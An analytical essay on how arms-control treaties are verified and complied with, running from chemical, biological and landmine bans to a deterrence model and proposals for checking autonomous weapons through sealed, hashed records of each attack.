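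Political scientists have debated whether a monetary rule changed governments' behavior. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that governments that had promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain foreign payments restricted them less than other governments did. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that most of the difference came from the conditions that had led those governments to make the promise. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then matched countries that had promised with similar ones that had not, and still found an effect. But matching works only for differences that researchers can measure, and they cannot measure a general staff's private opinion of a weapon. *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* describes similar problems with observational studies of human rights treaties and suggests that experiments could help, but nobody can assign arms treaties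 to countries at random.

Selection may also explain some of Hoffman's finding on enforcement. Governments accept penalties most readily in treaties they expect to comply with, so treaties with penalties would show better results even if nobody ever imposed one.

The bias can also make a treaty look worse than it is. In Hoffman's data, the treaty with the most harmful apparent effects is the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with more child labour. Nearly every state has joined it, so researchers have very few non-members to compare with members. A treaty that draws or pressures badly behaved governments into joining will have a worse record than one that admits only willing governments, but it may do more good. This happened with the Chemical Weapons Convention when Syria joined.

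### Chemical weapons before and after inspection

Chemical weapons allow a rough before-and-after comparison of a ban without verification and one with it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits their use in war but, like the CCW, has no inspectors and does not ban possession. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, although all four states had joined the protocol. In 1984 specialists sent by the UN Secretary-General confirmed that chemical weapons had injured Iranian soldiers, but the Security Council imposed no penalty and the Iraqi attacks grew.

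The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans possession as well as use, came into force in 1997 and has 193 parties. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), checks each party's declarations, watches the destruction of weapons and visits civilian chemical plants. By July 2023, when the United States finished destroying its stockpile, the parties had destroyed 72,304 tonnes of declared chemical agent, more than half of it Russia's, under OPCW supervision.

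Some of these chemical weapons would have been destroyed even without the treaty. The US Congress ordered the army to destroy most of its ageing stock in 1985, eight years before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature, and any army would want to be rid of leaking shells. Inspection probably made it easier to destroy the rest, because the United States and Russia could each see that the other was destroying its stock too. Even so, both countries missed the final deadline of 2012 by years.

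Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013. It joined within weeks, under threat of American air strikes, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. But the declaration was incomplete. Syrian government forces later used chlorine, an industrial chemical that the convention lets states keep for peaceful purposes, and in April 2017 they killed about 90 people with sarin at Khan Shaykhun.

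Inspectors did not prevent the chemical attacks in Syria, but they collected samples, interviewed witnesses and traced impurities in the sarin to Syria's own method of making it. No CCW body could have produced these findings. After Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN investigation that had blamed Syria, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the organisation name the users of chemical weapons. Three years later they voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a two-thirds vote when consensus fails. Under the CCW's customs, a single objection could have blocked either decision.

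States acting outside the treaty imposed the heavier penalties. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase in 2017 and struck again with Britain and France after chlorine killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018. Douma is the latest attack that the OPCW has attributed to the Syrian government. The strikes may have deterred the government from further attacks, or it may have had less need of chlorine after retaking the suburbs of Damascus.

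Russia is a harder case for those who think inspection works. In September 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Six months later somebody poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union, and Britain blamed the Russian state. The United States has since accused Russian troops of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, in Ukraine. Russia denies both accusations. Inspectors can count what a government declares, but a few grams of undeclared nerve agent are much harder to find. The Chemical Weapons Convention does let any party demand a challenge inspection at short notice anywhere on another party's territory, which that party cannot refuse. No party is known to have demanded one, perhaps because a search that found nothing would help the accused.

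### The biological treaty and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. A party that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three sponsors, had a veto.

The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. It used a civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover, employed tens of thousands of people, and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed infected meat. The United States suspected an accident at the plant but could not prove it, and the cause stayed in dispute until President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible. By then defectors had described the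 programme. South Africa ran a smaller programme in the 1980s while it was a party to the convention.

The Soviet germ weapons programme is the best evidence that a ban without verification can fail badly, but it is less clear that inspectors would have saved the ban. When British and American experts visited Soviet laboratories in January 1991, they saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine research, including a chamber for testing explosive releases of germs. Their hosts denied working on weapons. Such denials are hard to disprove because the same fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy its cultures in an afternoon. Thousands of tonnes of mustard gas are much harder to hide. The United States made a similar argument in 2001 when it rejected a draft inspection protocol, saying that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets.

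No party to the Biological Weapons Convention is known to have used biological weapons in war since the treaty came into force. Soviet leaders broke the ban on possession on an enormous scale while apparently obeying the ban on use, so non-use is weak evidence that a country has no biological weapons.

### Mines and cluster munitions

The Ottawa Convention and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions also ban possession but have no standing inspectorate. Their parties report every year on stocks and clearance, in much more detail than CCW parties do. If one party suspects another, it can ask for clarification through the UN Secretary-General. Under the Ottawa Convention a majority can then send a fact-finding mission, which the accused state must admit. Thailand has sought clarification from Cambodia, which it accused in July 2025 of laying mines along their disputed border. Cambodia denies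 the accusation.

Campaigners do most of the checking. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' annual survey, *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), describes its work as the "de facto monitoring regime" for both treaties, but says it is not a technical verification system. Its researchers mostly collect public information and do not report from war zones.

| Treaty | Who checks | Stocks destroyed by parties | Use or other serious breaches by parties | Use by states outside |
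|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Inspectorate | 72,304 tonnes of agent | Syria, and by Western accounts Russia | Syria before it joined |
| Biological weapons | Nobody | No reliable figure | Soviet and South African programmes | None established |
| Ottawa Convention | Reports, clarification, campaigners | Over 55 million mines | Yemen in 2011, apparently Ukraine | Russia, Myanmar, Iran, North Korea |
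| Cluster munitions | Reports, clarification, campaigners | About 1.5 million munitions, holding 179 million bomblets | No confirmed use | Russia, Ukraine, Syria, Myanmar |

The figures for mines and cluster munitions come from the governments that destroyed the weapons, so they are less reliable than the OPCW's. They are probably about right, because officers, contractors and journalists saw much of the destruction, and a government had little reason to join a voluntary ban and then hide weapons it could have kept by not joining.

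Parties have complied less consistently with the duties that take longer. Greece should have destroyed its mines by 2008 and Ukraine by 2010, but both still have some. More than fifty parties have not passed the laws that the Ottawa Convention requires. ICBL counts 32 parties that still have mined land to clear, 26 of which have been clearing it for twenty years or more. Nobody penalizes them, and a lack of money holds many of them back. The work continues, though. *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the British demining charity MAG, reports that 163 square kilometres were cleared and 115,000 anti-personnel mines destroyed in 2025.

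Finland and Poland are the members whose behaviour is least well explained by selection, the tendency of states to join treaties they would have obeyed anyway. Both feared a Russian invasion and joined the mine ban only in 2012, yet each destroyed about a million mines that its army had stored for use. The treaty therefore constrained them, even though no foreign inspectors checked their compliance. Non-members have also shown restraint, though less reliably. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992 but sent some to Ukraine, a party to the ban, in late 2024.

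### What the inspectors added

Verification seems to have helped most with the destruction of chemical stocks. The United States and Russia did not trust each other, and an outside body that weighed and monitored the shells gave each side better evidence than the other's word. In Syria, inspection also weakened the government's chemical arsenal. The government kept or rebuilt some sarin, but most of the later attacks used chlorine, which is far less deadly. A count of breaches doesn't show this change, because a chlorine barrel and a sarin bomb each count as one.

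The OPCW also made it harder for states to deny violations. Russia and Syria disputed its findings, but those findings gave other governments firmer evidence to vote on than intelligence from a rival of the accused state. The CCW has no comparable body.

Inspections did not make governments willing to punish violations. UN investigators confirmed in the 1980s that Iraq was using chemical weapons, and Iraq continued to use them. In Syria's case, the OPCW could suspend the country's voting rights, and three governments chose to fire missiles. This fits Hoffman's finding on enforcement reasonably well, though one war is weak evidence for a statistical result.

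The comparison is also weaker than it looks in the table. Only one of the four treaties has an inspectorate, so other features peculiar to chemical weapons could explain its record, including the old public horror of gas and the doubtful military value of a weapon that soldiers can defeat with masks. Compliance with the three treaties without inspectors ranges from the Soviet programme to a clean record on cluster-munition use, a wider spread than any gap between them and the chemical treaty.

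The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, provides limited further evidence on the value of verification. It limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, with frequent inspections. Its parties destroyed more than 50,000 weapons, which was a good result, but most of them wanted smaller armies at the time. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 over a dispute with NATO that had little to do with inspection, and left in 2023. Inspectors could report that Russia had stopped cooperating, but this was already public knowledge.

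Most CCW rules limit how weapons are used, so an inspector checking compliance would have to reach a battlefield, usually one that the suspect controls. The OPCW's team first entered the site of the Douma attack two weeks after it happened. Governments have been reluctant to create even weak mechanisms for overseeing wartime conduct in general. The ICRC's *Second Meeting of States on Strengthening Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2013) is part of a long effort to give the law of war a compliance system, mainly through regular meetings of states. In 2015, states failed to agree on such a system.

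### Leaving

Until recently, almost no state had left a treaty of this kind. Lithuania became the first to leave the cluster-munition convention, in March 2025. It had no cluster munitions, but its government argued that it could not rule out a weapon that Russia was using freely nearby. Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Finland had never joined that convention. All five countries then gave notice of withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. By June, 162 parties remained, according to *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (DevelopmentAid, 2026).

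The military need to leave the Mine Ban Treaty was in doubt until shortly before the withdrawals. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving, saying that more modern weapons could do the same job and that guarding minefields around the clock would tie up too many troops. In December 2024 his Estonian counterpart told a parliamentary committee that the country had no current need to withdraw. The Finnish military had said in 2022 that it did not regard anti-personnel mines as a critical capability. The defence ministers of the Baltic states and Poland nevertheless recommended withdrawal in March 2025, to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". The military assessment may have changed, but the wish to send Moscow a signal may have mattered as much.

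Better verification would not have kept these countries in the treaty. They were worried about Russia, not about other members hiding mines. Russia had never joined, and a treaty's inspectors have no powers over states outside it.

The way they left is also some evidence that they took the rules seriously. Finland, Lithuania and Poland all indicated that they would begin making mines, but only after their withdrawals took effect. A government that thought the treaty meaningless would hardly have spent months on parliamentary votes and notice periods. But their respect for the law did not keep them in the treaty once the threat had grown.

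The rules on leaving vary a good deal:

| Treaty | Notice | If the state is at war when the notice ends |
|---|---|---|
| CCW | One year | Bound until the conflict or occupation ends and protected people have gone home |
| Ottawa Convention | Six months | Bound until the conflict ends |
| Cluster munitions | Six months | Bound until the conflict ends |
| Chemical weapons | 90 days | No special rule |
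| Biological weapons | Three months | No special rule |

A party leaving the chemical or biological weapons treaty must tell the Security Council which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but it does not need the Council's approval.

On paper the CCW is the hardest to leave, but its terms would have made little difference in the Baltic. If Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had needed to give a year's notice, they would have left the Ottawa Convention in June 2026 instead of December 2025, while still at peace.

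The Ottawa Convention's wartime clause barred Ukraine from withdrawing while it was fighting Russia, so on 18 July 2025 Ukraine notified the UN that it was suspending the convention's operation until the war ended. The convention has no provision for suspension. According to ICBL, Ukraine's legal case rests on the general law of treaties, which sometimes releases a state from a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. When Ukraine signed, it was relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States had promised not to use force against it.

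The ICBL answers that this doctrine does not apply during armed conflict, citing Article 73 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. That overstates the article, which only leaves open how hostilities affect treaties. The campaign's other argument is much better. The Ottawa Convention forbids mines "under any circumstances", allows no reservations and postpones withdrawal in wartime, so the states that drafted it plainly meant it to bind states at war, including those that had been attacked.

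Ukraine has faced few consequences for suspending the Ottawa Treaty. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), a blog history of the convention, lists Canada and the UN among those who say the treaty does not allow a suspension, and *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025), a monitoring report carried by ReliefWeb, describes grave breaches. But ICBL found the public reaction of other parties "relatively muted". Most of them sympathise with Ukraine, and many send it weapons. The CCW's wartime clause has the same weakness, because the other parties would still have to decide whether to hold a state to its obligations.

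## Why states keep rules that nobody inspects

The parties to the Ottawa and cluster-munition conventions destroyed millions of weapons without inspectors, and India added metal to its mines even though no foreigner could check its depots. Several mechanisms could explain this, but each works only under certain conditions.

### Reciprocity

A state may keep a rule because it expects its enemy to drop the rule otherwise. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, consider fear of retaliation the main restraint on armies at war, ahead of foreign disapproval or a treaty's legal force. Early in the Second World War, they write, Hitler held back from bombing British cities because he expected Britain to reply in kind. German aircraft did bomb Warsaw and Rotterdam, as he had less to fear from Poland and the Netherlands. In August 1940 German crews strayed off course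 and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and Hitler then began the Blitz.

Reciprocity works only if the enemy can see a breach and respond to it, and if armed forces do not break the rule by accident. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) cites Morrow's conclusion from 48 wars between states that "unilateral restraint is rare".

Reciprocity is poorly suited to enforcing the CCW's rules on civilians. Both the Russian and Ukrainian armies have laid their mines mostly in Ukraine, so Ukraine cannot punish Russia for an unfenced minefield by leaving its own unfenced, because Ukrainian farmers would walk into both. Amended Protocol II also forbids directing mines at civilians as a reprisal, which rules out the most obvious form of retaliation. Reciprocity is more likely to work where armies use a weapon mainly against each other's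 soldiers and equipment, as they would use many autonomous weapons.

### Low value and stigma

States readily keep rules when they give up little by doing so, as with the ban on blinding lasers. This holds only while the weapon stays unattractive, and new technology can change that. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) contrasts chemical and biological weapons, which are unreliable and hard to control, with AI, which has "extreme strategic value" for armies and companies alike. The contrast is fair for AI as a whole, but a protocol would cover particular weapons, some of which have substitutes.

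The low military value of gas only partly explains the restraint on its use. Scharre and Lamberth point out that even the threat of gas makes enemy troops fight in masks, which restrict their sight, breathing and aim. They argue that far more armies would use gas if only military value counted, and that fear of retaliation and the suffering gas causes hold them back.

Stigma works only if the public can recognise the weapon and the government cares what the public thinks. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of fear. In the First World War Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet, although no treaty required it to. It had heard reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any German they found carrying one.

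### Lawyers, courts and suppliers

Some of the pressure to comply comes from inside a government. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires legal reviews of new weapons. The United States has not joined it, but *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) lists separate regulations for such reviews in the US army, navy and air force. Training can then turn the legal reviewers' conclusions into habit. A soldier who has learnt one drill for recording a minefield will probably follow it without thinking about the treaty that requires the record.

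Legal review works best when lawyers see a weapon early, have the authority to stop it, and can apply a definite rule, such as the landmine protocol's standard for detectability. *Weapons Law*, a collection of posts on the military-law blog Articles of War, notes that AI systems pose serious legal and practical problems for reviewers. Lawyers can also help an army keep a weapon, as the US Army's lawyers did in 1994 when they concluded that its rifle laser would remain legal under a ban.

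Domestic law can supply the penalties that the CCW lacks. The American War Crimes Act makes it a federal crime to wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of Amended Protocol II. But such penalties work only if prosecutors are willing to charge their own country's soldiers. American prosecutors first brought charges under the act in December 2023, against four men on the Russian side in Ukraine. Governments can also set such laws aside. Congress had barred exports of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 per cent, but President Biden waived the bar in July 2023 to send older ones to Ukraine.

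Allies and suppliers can penalize states too. In 1982 the Reagan administration suspended sales of cluster munitions to Israel because of how Israel had used them in Lebanon. The suspension lasted six years, but in 2006 Israel again fired American-made cluster munitions into Lebanon. This kind of pressure requires a supplier that the buyer cannot easily replace and that is willing to confront an ally.

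Lamberth and Scharre see advanced chips as a possible chokepoint for AI, and the United States restricted exports of these chips to China in October 2022. They also note that training a large model takes far more computing power than running it. Chip controls might therefore slow the development of an advanced system but would do little about a trained program already installed in a munition.

### A model of restraint

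Reciprocity is the easiest of these mechanisms to express in numbers. Even under treaties with inspectors, it is up to the other states to punish a violation, as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out. In this model, the other side punishes a violation by ceasing to comply.

Two states choose every year whether to keep a rule. Each gets a payoff of R in a year when both keep it. A state that cheats gets T that year, and each gets P in every year after restraint has ended. T is larger than R, so cheating is tempting, and R is larger than P, so both prefer mutual restraint to none. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the value a state places on next year's payoff relative to this year's. If a state cheats, its rival detects it with probability q, and detection ends restraint permanently from the following year.

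Cheating once gains a state T − R. If the rival finds out, the state loses R − P in every later year. The present value of that loss is (R − P)(d + d² + d³ + …), which equals d(R − P)/(1 − d). Since the loss occurs only with probability q, cheating does not pay if

q × d(R − P)/(1 − d) ≥ T − R

or, rearranged,

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / [d(R − P)].

A state that plans to cheat every year until its rival notices faces the same threshold.

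With the illustrative values T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, cheating gains 2 and risks a loss worth 18. To deter cheating, the rival must therefore have at least a 2 in 18 chance of noticing it, or about 11 per cent. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Cheating pays more (T = 9) | 33% |
| The future counts for less (d = 0.5) | 100% |
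| Restraint resumes after three years of punishment | 41% |
| A false alarm ends restraint in one honest year out of twenty | 21% |

If the stakes are modest, a rule can survive without inspectors, because intelligence services, journalists and surgeons need to catch only about one breach in nine. But if T were above 21, inspectors could not save the rule, because even certain detection would not deter cheating. A government that fears losing a war within months will care little about later years, which has the same effect as a low d.

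Lighter punishment makes cheating more attractive, but with permanent punishment a mistake can end restraint for good. At the false-alarm rate in the last row, two honest states would abandon restraint after twenty years on average, much as stray bombers ended it in 1940.

The model has only two states, equal to each other, while the CCW has 128 parties and some important states remain outside it. The model also treats each government as a single decision-maker, so it can represent stigma, lawyers and courts only as reductions in T. Finally, it assumes that the rival knows who cheated and responds, although governments often don't respond to a breach.

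The assumption that states do better under mutual restraint than under open competition (R exceeds P) may be the most doubtful one for autonomous weapons. A government that expects to win an open competition has no reason to want mutual restraint, however good the monitoring is.

### When inspection reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why states often refuse inspections even when cheating is unlikely to be detected without them. In its model, one state may arm secretly while another watches it and can respond with war or an arms race. An agreement without inspection holds if the watching state's own intelligence is good enough relative to the temptation to cheat. If an agreement includes inspection, what the inspectors learn must also not help the watching state so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement.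 No agreement is possible if the inspection needed for reassurance is more than the inspected state can safely allow.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspectors learned only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, even with a huge temptation to cheat. In the simpler model, agreement is harder to reach because a cheater profits for a full year before its rival reacts. That assumption may suit rules on use better, since a surprise attack can succeed before anyone responds.

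The problem was at its worst in Iraq in the 1990s, where the office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also guarded him. Inspectors who questioned its staff would have learnt how to reach him at a time when the United States was encouraging coups. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and Washington took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspection because it feared that France would discover how few arms Britain had. The great powers did limit battleships in 1922 and 1930, because spies could count them in the shipyards.

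Better procedures can ease the trade-off. While negotiating the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections almost anywhere, then realised that it could not accept them itself. It later devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile at one Soviet factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's later book argues that political uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can also make agreements possible.

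An army that let inspectors test the recognition software in a loitering munition might reveal which vehicles the software fails to recognise. An enemy that knew this could disguise its howitzers accordingly.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine which technologies suffer most from this problem. They sort 24 technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian versions, and by how widely armies and the civilian economy use them. If the versions look alike, inspectors need to look closely, and if the technology is everywhere, they will see many unrelated secrets. Technologies with both traits fall into a "dead zone" with almost no agreements. That zone includes cyber weapons and, since 2006, drones. Military and civilian nuclear plants are hard to tell apart, but they are separate from other forces, so states have accepted inspectors. Laser weapons are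 easier to tell from civilian lasers, but lasers are widely used, and states have relied on their own intelligence to monitor the weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the one exception in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe count it in favour of their theory because it has serious verification problems, but it also shows that states will sometimes sign a treaty they cannot check. They expect military AI to fall into the dead zone too. However, their test is whether an observer can tell military from civilian technology, while a protocol on autonomous weapons would mostly have to distinguish one military system from another. The howitzer munition, for example, is clearly military, but an observer would still need to know whether a person approved its target.

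For technologies in the dead zone, they suggest regulating what states do instead of what they own, even though other states can then respond only after the damage is done. Most CCW rules already take this approach.

### Which weapons resist regulation

Watts, a law professor and US Army reserve lawyer, looked at weapons from poison and crossbows to nuclear bombs and identified six properties that affect whether states will regulate them. The last column of the table is a rough judgment of how these properties apply to autonomous weapons.

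| Property | Watts's finding | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | States rarely give up weapons that win wars or reach otherwise protected enemies | Resistant where they outpace people or work despite jamming |
| Novelty | Mixed record | Unclear |
| Deployment | Widely deployed weapons resist bans more than limits on use | Resistant for types in service |
| Medical compatibility | Weapons resist regulation if hospitals can treat the wounds they cause | Resistant, since most use ordinary warheads |
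| Disruptiveness | Attempts to suppress weapons that upset the military order usually fail | Probably resistant |
| Notoriety | Public disapproval helps regulation | Tolerant |

Watts does not claim that these properties settle the outcome, and he allows that states may accept limits on a weapon's use even when they would reject a ban. He gives incendiary weapons as an example of weapons that are hard to ban. They reach soldiers inside bunkers and trenches better than almost any other weapon, which helps to explain why Protocol III did not ban them.

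Scharre and Lamberth weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness". They also ask whether the rule is clear, whether armies can follow it and check on each other, and how many states must cooperate for it to work. They find that complete bans survive war better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Before the First World War, for example, the law required a submarine to surface and warn a merchant ship before sinking it. Germany tried to comply at first, but even a lightly armed merchant ship could threaten a surfaced submarine.

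Their evidence for complete bans is weaker than it looks, because states mostly accept such bans on weapons they can do without. If both accounts are right, though, the CCW has a problem, because states accept limits on use more readily than bans, but armies find those limits harder to keep.

### Whether an unverified treaty is worse than none

Some critics think an unverified treaty does harm because an honest state gives up a useful weapon, then discovers in a war that a dishonest state secretly kept it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, adds that the United States avoids confronting violators to protect the arms-control process, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Lamberth and Scharre describe the same tendency less critically, noting that domestic institutions can keep a democracy complying after its enemy has broken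 a treaty.

The treaty on intermediate-range missiles gives this argument some support. Its inspections ended in 2001, as planned. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019.

The harm an unverified treaty does depends on how badly a state suffers when it is deceived. Suppose, in the earlier example, that a state gets 0 in a year when its rival cheats, compared with 3 under mutual restraint and 1 without a treaty. An honest state is then better off with the treaty as long as its rival cheats in fewer than two years out of three. If the state loses a war because it was deceived, and the payoff is −20, the treaty is worth having only if the rival cheats less than about 9 per cent of the time.

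Most CCW rules are probably closer to the first case, since a state is unlikely to lose a war because its enemy failed to fence a minefield. A ban on possessing an autonomous weapon that could decide a war would be closer to the second.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses the Biological Weapons Convention to argue that agreements on military AI may bring little security without credible verification. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which violated the convention, supports that argument. But it does not show that the convention left the United States worse off, since President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed.

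Klassen's *Risking a New Blitzkrieg* compares a ban on autonomous weapons with the disarmament of Germany after the First World War. That case is mainly a warning about enforcement. According to Coe and Vaynman, British and French officials believed that Allied supervision of German forces worked while it lasted. The Allies later withdrew it, and Germany announced conscription in 1935.

Defenders of unverified treaties reply that engineers can design weapons to a common rule, officers can teach it, and other governments can cite it when they apply pressure. Because of Amended Protocol II, a deminer who finds a new plastic mine can say that a party has broken a specific promise, not just that the mine is cruel. But somebody still has to act on the accusation. The legal scholar Lena Trabucco sees the rules on expanding bullets as evidence that the law is fragile when enforcement is weak, and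 she credits strong institutions as well as taboo for the better record on chemical weapons.

Scharre and Lamberth's finding that legal status has little effect on compliance weakens the arguments both for and against a treaty. If it is right, a treaty would add little to an informal understanding, but it would also be unlikely to hold honest states to a bad agreement.

No CCW protocol has produced a clear example of a party that gave up a system its army wanted, discovered that another party was secretly using the same system, and still felt unable to respond. Such an example would strengthen the critics' case. Ukraine comes closest, since it remains bound by Amended Protocol II while Russia appears to break it. But that protocol lets Ukraine use most kinds of mines, and Ukraine suspended the stricter Ottawa Convention when it wanted more freedom to use them.

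Evidence for the defenders would include parties spending real money to redesign weapons, states outside a protocol following its rules, or suppliers cutting off a violator and citing the protocol. India's and Pakistan's detectable mines are mild evidence of such redesign, though the metal was cheap. Evidence of pressure on violators is weaker. Western governments have imposed heavy sanctions on Russia for invading Ukraine, but none appears to have penalized it specifically for breaching the CCW's rules on mines or incendiary weapons.

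## Whether limits on autonomy can be checked

In the model of restraint, when the stakes are modest, a rival has to catch only about one breach in nine for restraint to hold. Even that rate could be hard to achieve for autonomous weapons, because a breach may happen entirely inside a computer.

A small armed drone with a camera, a radio link and a processor can attack a truck that a soldier has picked out on video and ordered it to strike, or its software can pick out the truck and attack on its own. The aircraft, the warhead and the wreckage are the same in both cases. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned that converting a remotely controlled weapon could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch".

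*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that military AI has no equivalent of the measurements inspectors use to check for banned missiles and chemical weapons. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside a factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left it, as Uppsala University (2026) recounts. They were looking for the banned SS-20 missile, which resembled the permitted SS-25 from the outside. Inspectors in the field could tell the two missiles apart by the neutrons their different warheads gave off. Chemical inspectors can send a soil sample to several laboratories and compare the results. Researchers can partly explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, but not yet well enough to give evidence that all experts would accept.

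Software also changes much faster than missiles do, so an inspection shows only what a weapon could do that day. Lamberth and Scharre consider inspections a weak option until someone solves the problem of later updates.

### What there is to check

An inspector could look for evidence at four stages of a weapon's life.

| Stage | Question | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Can the weapon attack without a person's approval? | Software, chips, wiring |
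| Testing | Has the army tried it in that mode, and how often did it err? | Trial ranges, test reports |
| Deployment | Which units have it, and with what limits? | Depots, control stations, mission files |
| Attack | Who or what chose this target? | Records, wreckage, witnesses |

Design is the hardest stage to check. Gubrud and Altmann, who want a ban, call it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) therefore proposes checking that a person controlled each attack.

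Testing is easier to detect. Gubrud and Altmann expect the most powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive trials, which an army would struggle to hide. This argument is more convincing for a swarm designed to sink warships than for a cheap drone with a new program. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspections of military factories as highly feasible within two to four years. But its example is novel weapons of mass destruction, and it identifies secrecy and a lack of political will as likely large obstacles.

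Governments can also check their own designs through legal reviews. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a third expert meeting that Australia convened on how to review these weapons. A review may stop an unlawful weapon, but it gives other states no evidence unless the government shares the review.

The set of elements that experts adopted in September 2026 permits many autonomous weapons within limits. Under a protocol like that, proof that a drone can choose its own targets would usually show only that the rules apply to it. To find a breach, investigators would have to know how the army deployed the drone or what happened in a particular attack.

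### Sealed records of attacks

Under Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, the army keeps a full record of each attack, including the video the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The control console and the weapon each carry a "glass box", a recorder whose hardware and software are open for anyone to study. The boxes store only the times of events and a hash, which is a code calculated from the record.

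A hash is a short code computed from data that can reveal whether the data has been changed. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) gives the example of a common hash function that reduces the Book of Genesis to 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text would produce a very different code, and nobody can work back from the code to the text.

Suppose a drone fires a missile at a minibus, and the passengers' government alleges that no person chose the target. The console's box holds a hash of the record, stamped 14:05:11, when the operator gave the order, and the drone's box shows a launch at 14:05:12. Right after the launch, the console sent its hash to the drone by radio, so a copy in the drone's box shows that the two were in contact. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes on their next visit. Months later, when the video can no longer help the enemy, the organisation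 asks for the full record and hashes it again. If the hashes match, nobody has altered the record since the attack.

Altmann (2024) suggests in *Verification Is Possible* that the organisation could choose which attacks to check at random or because something looked suspicious, and that it would probably wait no more than about a year.

This kind of verification would reveal fairly little secret information. Inspectors never see the weapon's source code or training data, which Türkiye has said states should not have to share. Gubrud and Altmann say that a stolen database of codes would contain only "strings of gibberish". This slightly understates the risk, because the time stamps would show when an army attacked and how often.

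A matching code proves that a record is unaltered, but not that the operator understood what was on the screen. The record is equally valid whether an officer approves a strike after two seconds or studies the video for two minutes first. Investigators could at least see the difference once they had the video.

They would also need to know that no records were missing. Developers of civilian software have met this problem when recording what AI agents do. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) reports that its own system once treated a set of individually valid records as complete when some might have been missing. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) argues that people trust aircraft flight recorders because someone other than the crew builds, seals and opens them. The glass boxes would have some of this independence because inspectors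 would examine them, but the army would hold the recordings.

The scheme works best for a drone that fires a missile and flies home, because a loitering munition destroys its recorder along with the target. Altmann proposes that such a weapon send its data to the control station just before it strikes, but says the rules for this still need to be worked out. If a soldier chooses a target and the enemy jams the radio link in the last few seconds, a lawful attack could leave an incomplete record.

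Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armies already record their remotely controlled attacks. This is plausible for large drones that cost millions of dollars. But *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) reports that Russia and Ukraine have each fielded more than a million drones. Registering and inspecting that many recorders would be an enormous job.

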